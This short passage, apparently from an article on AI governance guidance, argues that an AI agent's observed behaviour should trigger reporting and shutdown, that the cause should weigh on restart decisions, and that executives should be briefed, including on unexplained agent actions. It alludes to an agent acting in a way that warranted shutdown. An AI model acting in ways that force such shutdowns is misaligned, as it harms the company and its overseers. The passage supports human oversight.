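Behaviour is the right trigger for reporting and shutdown, because people can establish it quickly and the harm doesn't depend on the motive. The cause should matter when the company decides whether to restart. According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the relevant risks. If nobody has found out why the agent acted as it did, the briefing needs to include that as a risk.
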